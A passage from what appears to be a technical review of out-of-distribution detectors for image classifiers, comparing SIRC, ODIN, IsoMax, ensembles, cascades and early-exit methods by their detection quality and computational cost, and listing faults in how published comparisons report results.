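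In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) showed that a better OOD detector can make the complete system worse. They used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. The energy score separated ID from OOD inputs better than MSP did, but only because it gave the classifier's mistakes scores closer to those of its correct answers. It was no better than MSP at separating OOD inputs from correct answers, so the complete system did worse. Across their experiments, the ranking of detectors changed with the share of OOD inputs, the OOD dataset, and the relative weight given to accepting a misclassified input and accepting an OOD one.

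Their own detector, SIRC, tries to keep MSP's ability to catch errors while adding information about OOD inputs. It starts from the classifier's doubt, 1 − p, where p is the MSP score. It then multiplies the doubt by a factor that depends on a second score s, such as the sum of the absolute feature values:

SIRC score = −(1 − p) · [1 + exp(−(s − μ + 3σ)/σ)]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s on ID inputs. The factor is 1.05 for an input with an average s and 21 for one six standard deviations lower. Ordinary inputs therefore keep nearly the same ranking as under MSP, while inputs with unusual features are penalized heavily. SIRC matched or beat MSP across the OOD datasets and convolutional networks in the study. With this choice of s, SIRC needs only values that the forward pass already produces, so it adds almost no computation.

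### One table or several

Macêdo and colleagues favor comparing detectors with different side effects separately. Their main comparison is between IsoMax and ordinary training, and they put ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and ACET in another table, which they label "unfair". They argue that detection metrics reflect these methods' better detection but not the slower inference, adversarial training or extra tuning behind it. Macêdo and Ludermir later compared only detectors that, by their criteria, neither slow inference nor lower accuracy.

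Where cost is no concern, Macêdo and colleagues suggest adding a costly detector to a network trained with IsoMax. In their results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding ODIN lowered IsoMax's average FPR95 from 54.9% to 16.9%. If 1% of inputs are OOD, this 38-point drop saves more than ODIN costs to run on the slow CPU when each accepted OOD input costs more than 0.9 cents. They tuned ODIN on OOD images, though, so a user without such images would probably gain less.

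The case for including costly detectors is even stronger when OOD inputs are rare but dangerous. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that classifies a bear as a car. Suppose one image in 100,000 contains an object like the bear and ODIN lowers FPR by 10 points. At the slow CPU's price, ODIN is worth running if accepting such an image costs more than $34, which is far less than the cost of a collision.

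A detector that instead raises e by one point would need m to exceed about 10,000 times E. Such a high ratio is much harder to justify, because ordinary classification errors on the road can also cause collisions. Macêdo and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against detectors that lower accuracy, but weaker against those that only add computation, unless the answer comes too late.

A single table with columns for input preprocessing, inference slowdown and loss of classification accuracy lets readers compare all the detectors. Readers who can't accept slower inference can ignore the slow detectors, and others can see what they would gain by using them. That gain is hard to see when the slow and fast detectors are in separate tables.

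### Spending the same computation on something else

Comparing ODIN with MSP on the same network shows what the extra passes achieve, but not whether another method would do better with the same compute. A detector that takes 4F per input should also be compared with an ensemble of four networks, or with one larger classifier that takes 4F. If an efficient implementation reduces ODIN to 3F, the alternatives should use 3F as well.

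These alternatives may also improve classification accuracy, which matters a lot when OOD inputs are rare. In the example where m is ten times E, lowering e by one point helps almost as much as lowering FPR by 10 points. An ensemble could therefore match ODIN in that example even if it detected OOD inputs no better than a single network.

Xia and Bouganis (2023) tested two of these uses of computation. They trained five sizes of two efficient network families, EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, on ImageNet, using two random seeds for each size. They then compared the two-network ensembles with larger single networks that needed similar computation. The ensembles were more efficient at higher levels of computation, and they improved results on OOD data more reliably than larger networks did. The comparison didn't include ODIN, so it doesn't show which of the three is best.

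Neither alternative is a complete solution. Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well a network's features could separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of photographs from other classes. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95%. AUROC improved with network size, but very slowly.

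They also argue that ensembles measure uncertainty about which class is correct, and that this uncertainty shrinks as ID training data grows, whether or not OOD inputs exist. Their experiment for this varied only the last layer of one network, so it is weaker evidence about full ensembles. ODIN relies on the same kind of classifier, so these criticisms are not a reason to prefer it to ensembles.

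Detectors that use equal computation per input can still differ in training computation and storage. Training three more ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, to make an ensemble of four, takes about a billion forward passes' worth of computation. ODIN adds the equivalent of three forward passes per image, so its extra computation would reach that total after 346 million images, or nearly a year at a million images a day. The ensemble also needs four times the storage for weights, but it needs no gradients at inference, and its four passes can run in parallel.

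### Running a costly detector on only a few inputs

A cascade computes a cheap score for every input and uses the costly detector only where it might change the decision. Suppose the system computes MSP first and then runs ODIN on the 10% of inputs nearest the MSP threshold. It accepts or rejects the others straight away. ODIN adds 3F to the first forward pass, so the average is

F + 0.10 × 3F = 1.3F

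This assumes that the backward pass takes 2F and that the program kept the activations from the first forward pass. The average is also 1.3F if the program skips the weight gradients but has to repeat the first forward pass.

Xia and Bouganis's 2023 experiments are the closest test of this idea, although the extra computation comes from a second network of the same kind instead of ODIN. Earlier cascades passed on every input the first network was unsure about. That improves accuracy efficiently, but it wastes computation on inputs so uncertain that the system would reject them anyway. Xia and Bouganis passed on only inputs near the accept-or-reject threshold. With a window of 15 percentiles on either side of the threshold, 30% of inputs go to the second network, so the average is again 1.3F.

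With the error rate on accepted inputs held at 5%, a cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks accepted about as many inputs as a single, larger EfficientNet-B4, using less than 30% of the computation. The cascade performed like the full ensemble near its chosen threshold and more like a single network further away. Metrics that average over all thresholds, such as AUROC, therefore don't suit a cascade with a fixed window.

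ODIN needs its own threshold when used as the second stage, because at T = 1000 its scores are all close to 1/N and can't be compared directly with MSP scores. A user could choose this threshold on ID validation images so that the whole cascade accepts 95% of them.

A cascade can't correct a first-stage mistake if the input's score falls outside the window around the threshold. In the ten-photograph example, the threshold was 0.52 and the car scored 0.90. The three photographs nearest the threshold are the deer, the road sign and the chair, so if the window held only those three, the cascade would not send the car to ODIN. If most accepted OOD inputs have high scores like the car's, a wider window or a better first-stage score would help more than a better second stage.

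The average also depends on the share of OOD inputs. If the window contains 10% of ID inputs but 40% of OOD inputs, the system averages 1.31F when 1% of inputs are OOD and 1.75F when half are.

A cascade also does not shorten the slowest cases. On the slow CPU, sending a tenth of the images to ODIN raises the DenseNet's average time from 18.1 ms to about 44 ms. The processor could then handle ten images a second, which it could not do if every image went to ODIN. But each image sent to ODIN would still take almost 280 ms. If the deadline is 100 ms, the second step of the selection procedure rules out the cascade too.

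Other systems save time by stopping partway through a single network. *MOOD*, a 2021 detector unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name, attaches classifiers at several depths to catch easy OOD inputs early. In the best case, it reduced computation by 71% while keeping detection competitive.

*Halt the Hallucination* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts one check near the network's entrance, where it measures fine detail, and another in the middle layers. Only inputs that pass both reach the final classifier. The paper reports 32% less computation, but accepted inputs still run through the whole network. Saving 32% of a full forward pass on average therefore requires rejecting at least 32% of inputs early. A system that receives 1% OOD inputs and rejects 5% of ID inputs could save at most about 6%.

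The early checks also help much more with some OOD inputs than with others. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Peng and colleagues lowered average FPR95 from the best competing detector's 33.6% to 22.8%. More than half of that improvement came from handwritten digits, where FPR95 fell from 34.5% to 0.05%. On scene photographs from Places365, FPR95 rose from 67.8% to 70.6%.

### Faults in published comparisons

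Several common reporting faults make it hard to apply the selection procedure to published results:

- Some papers time the score without the network, as *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* does. If the forward pass takes 20 ms, two scores that take 0.1 ms and 1 ms differ tenfold on such a chart but by less than 5% from end to end.
- Some results omit ID accuracy. Peng and colleagues chose computation, FPR95 and AUROC as their metrics. OpenOOD's main table does have an accuracy column, but the entries for two training-based detectors, CIDER and NPOS, are blank. Both train the network without its final classification layer, and their official code doesn't include an accuracy test. A reader can't check either detector against a minimum accuracy.
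- Many papers use only one batch size. Macêdo and colleagues timed single images, while *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* timed batches of 200. Batch size can change detection as well as speed. With Places as the OOD set, DART's AUROC was 96.3% in batches of 200 but 76.1% when images arrived singly after a 200-image warm-up. Part of this gap may come from calculating AUROC over the whole stream instead of averaging it over batches.
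- Some tables rank detectors of unequal cost without showing the difference. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, MSP has an FPR95 of 84.4%, ODIN 81.0% and CIDER 46.9%. ODIN needs far more computation than MSP, and CIDER needs special training. The table has no column for computation or training, so a reader would have to look up each method to find out what the lower figures cost.
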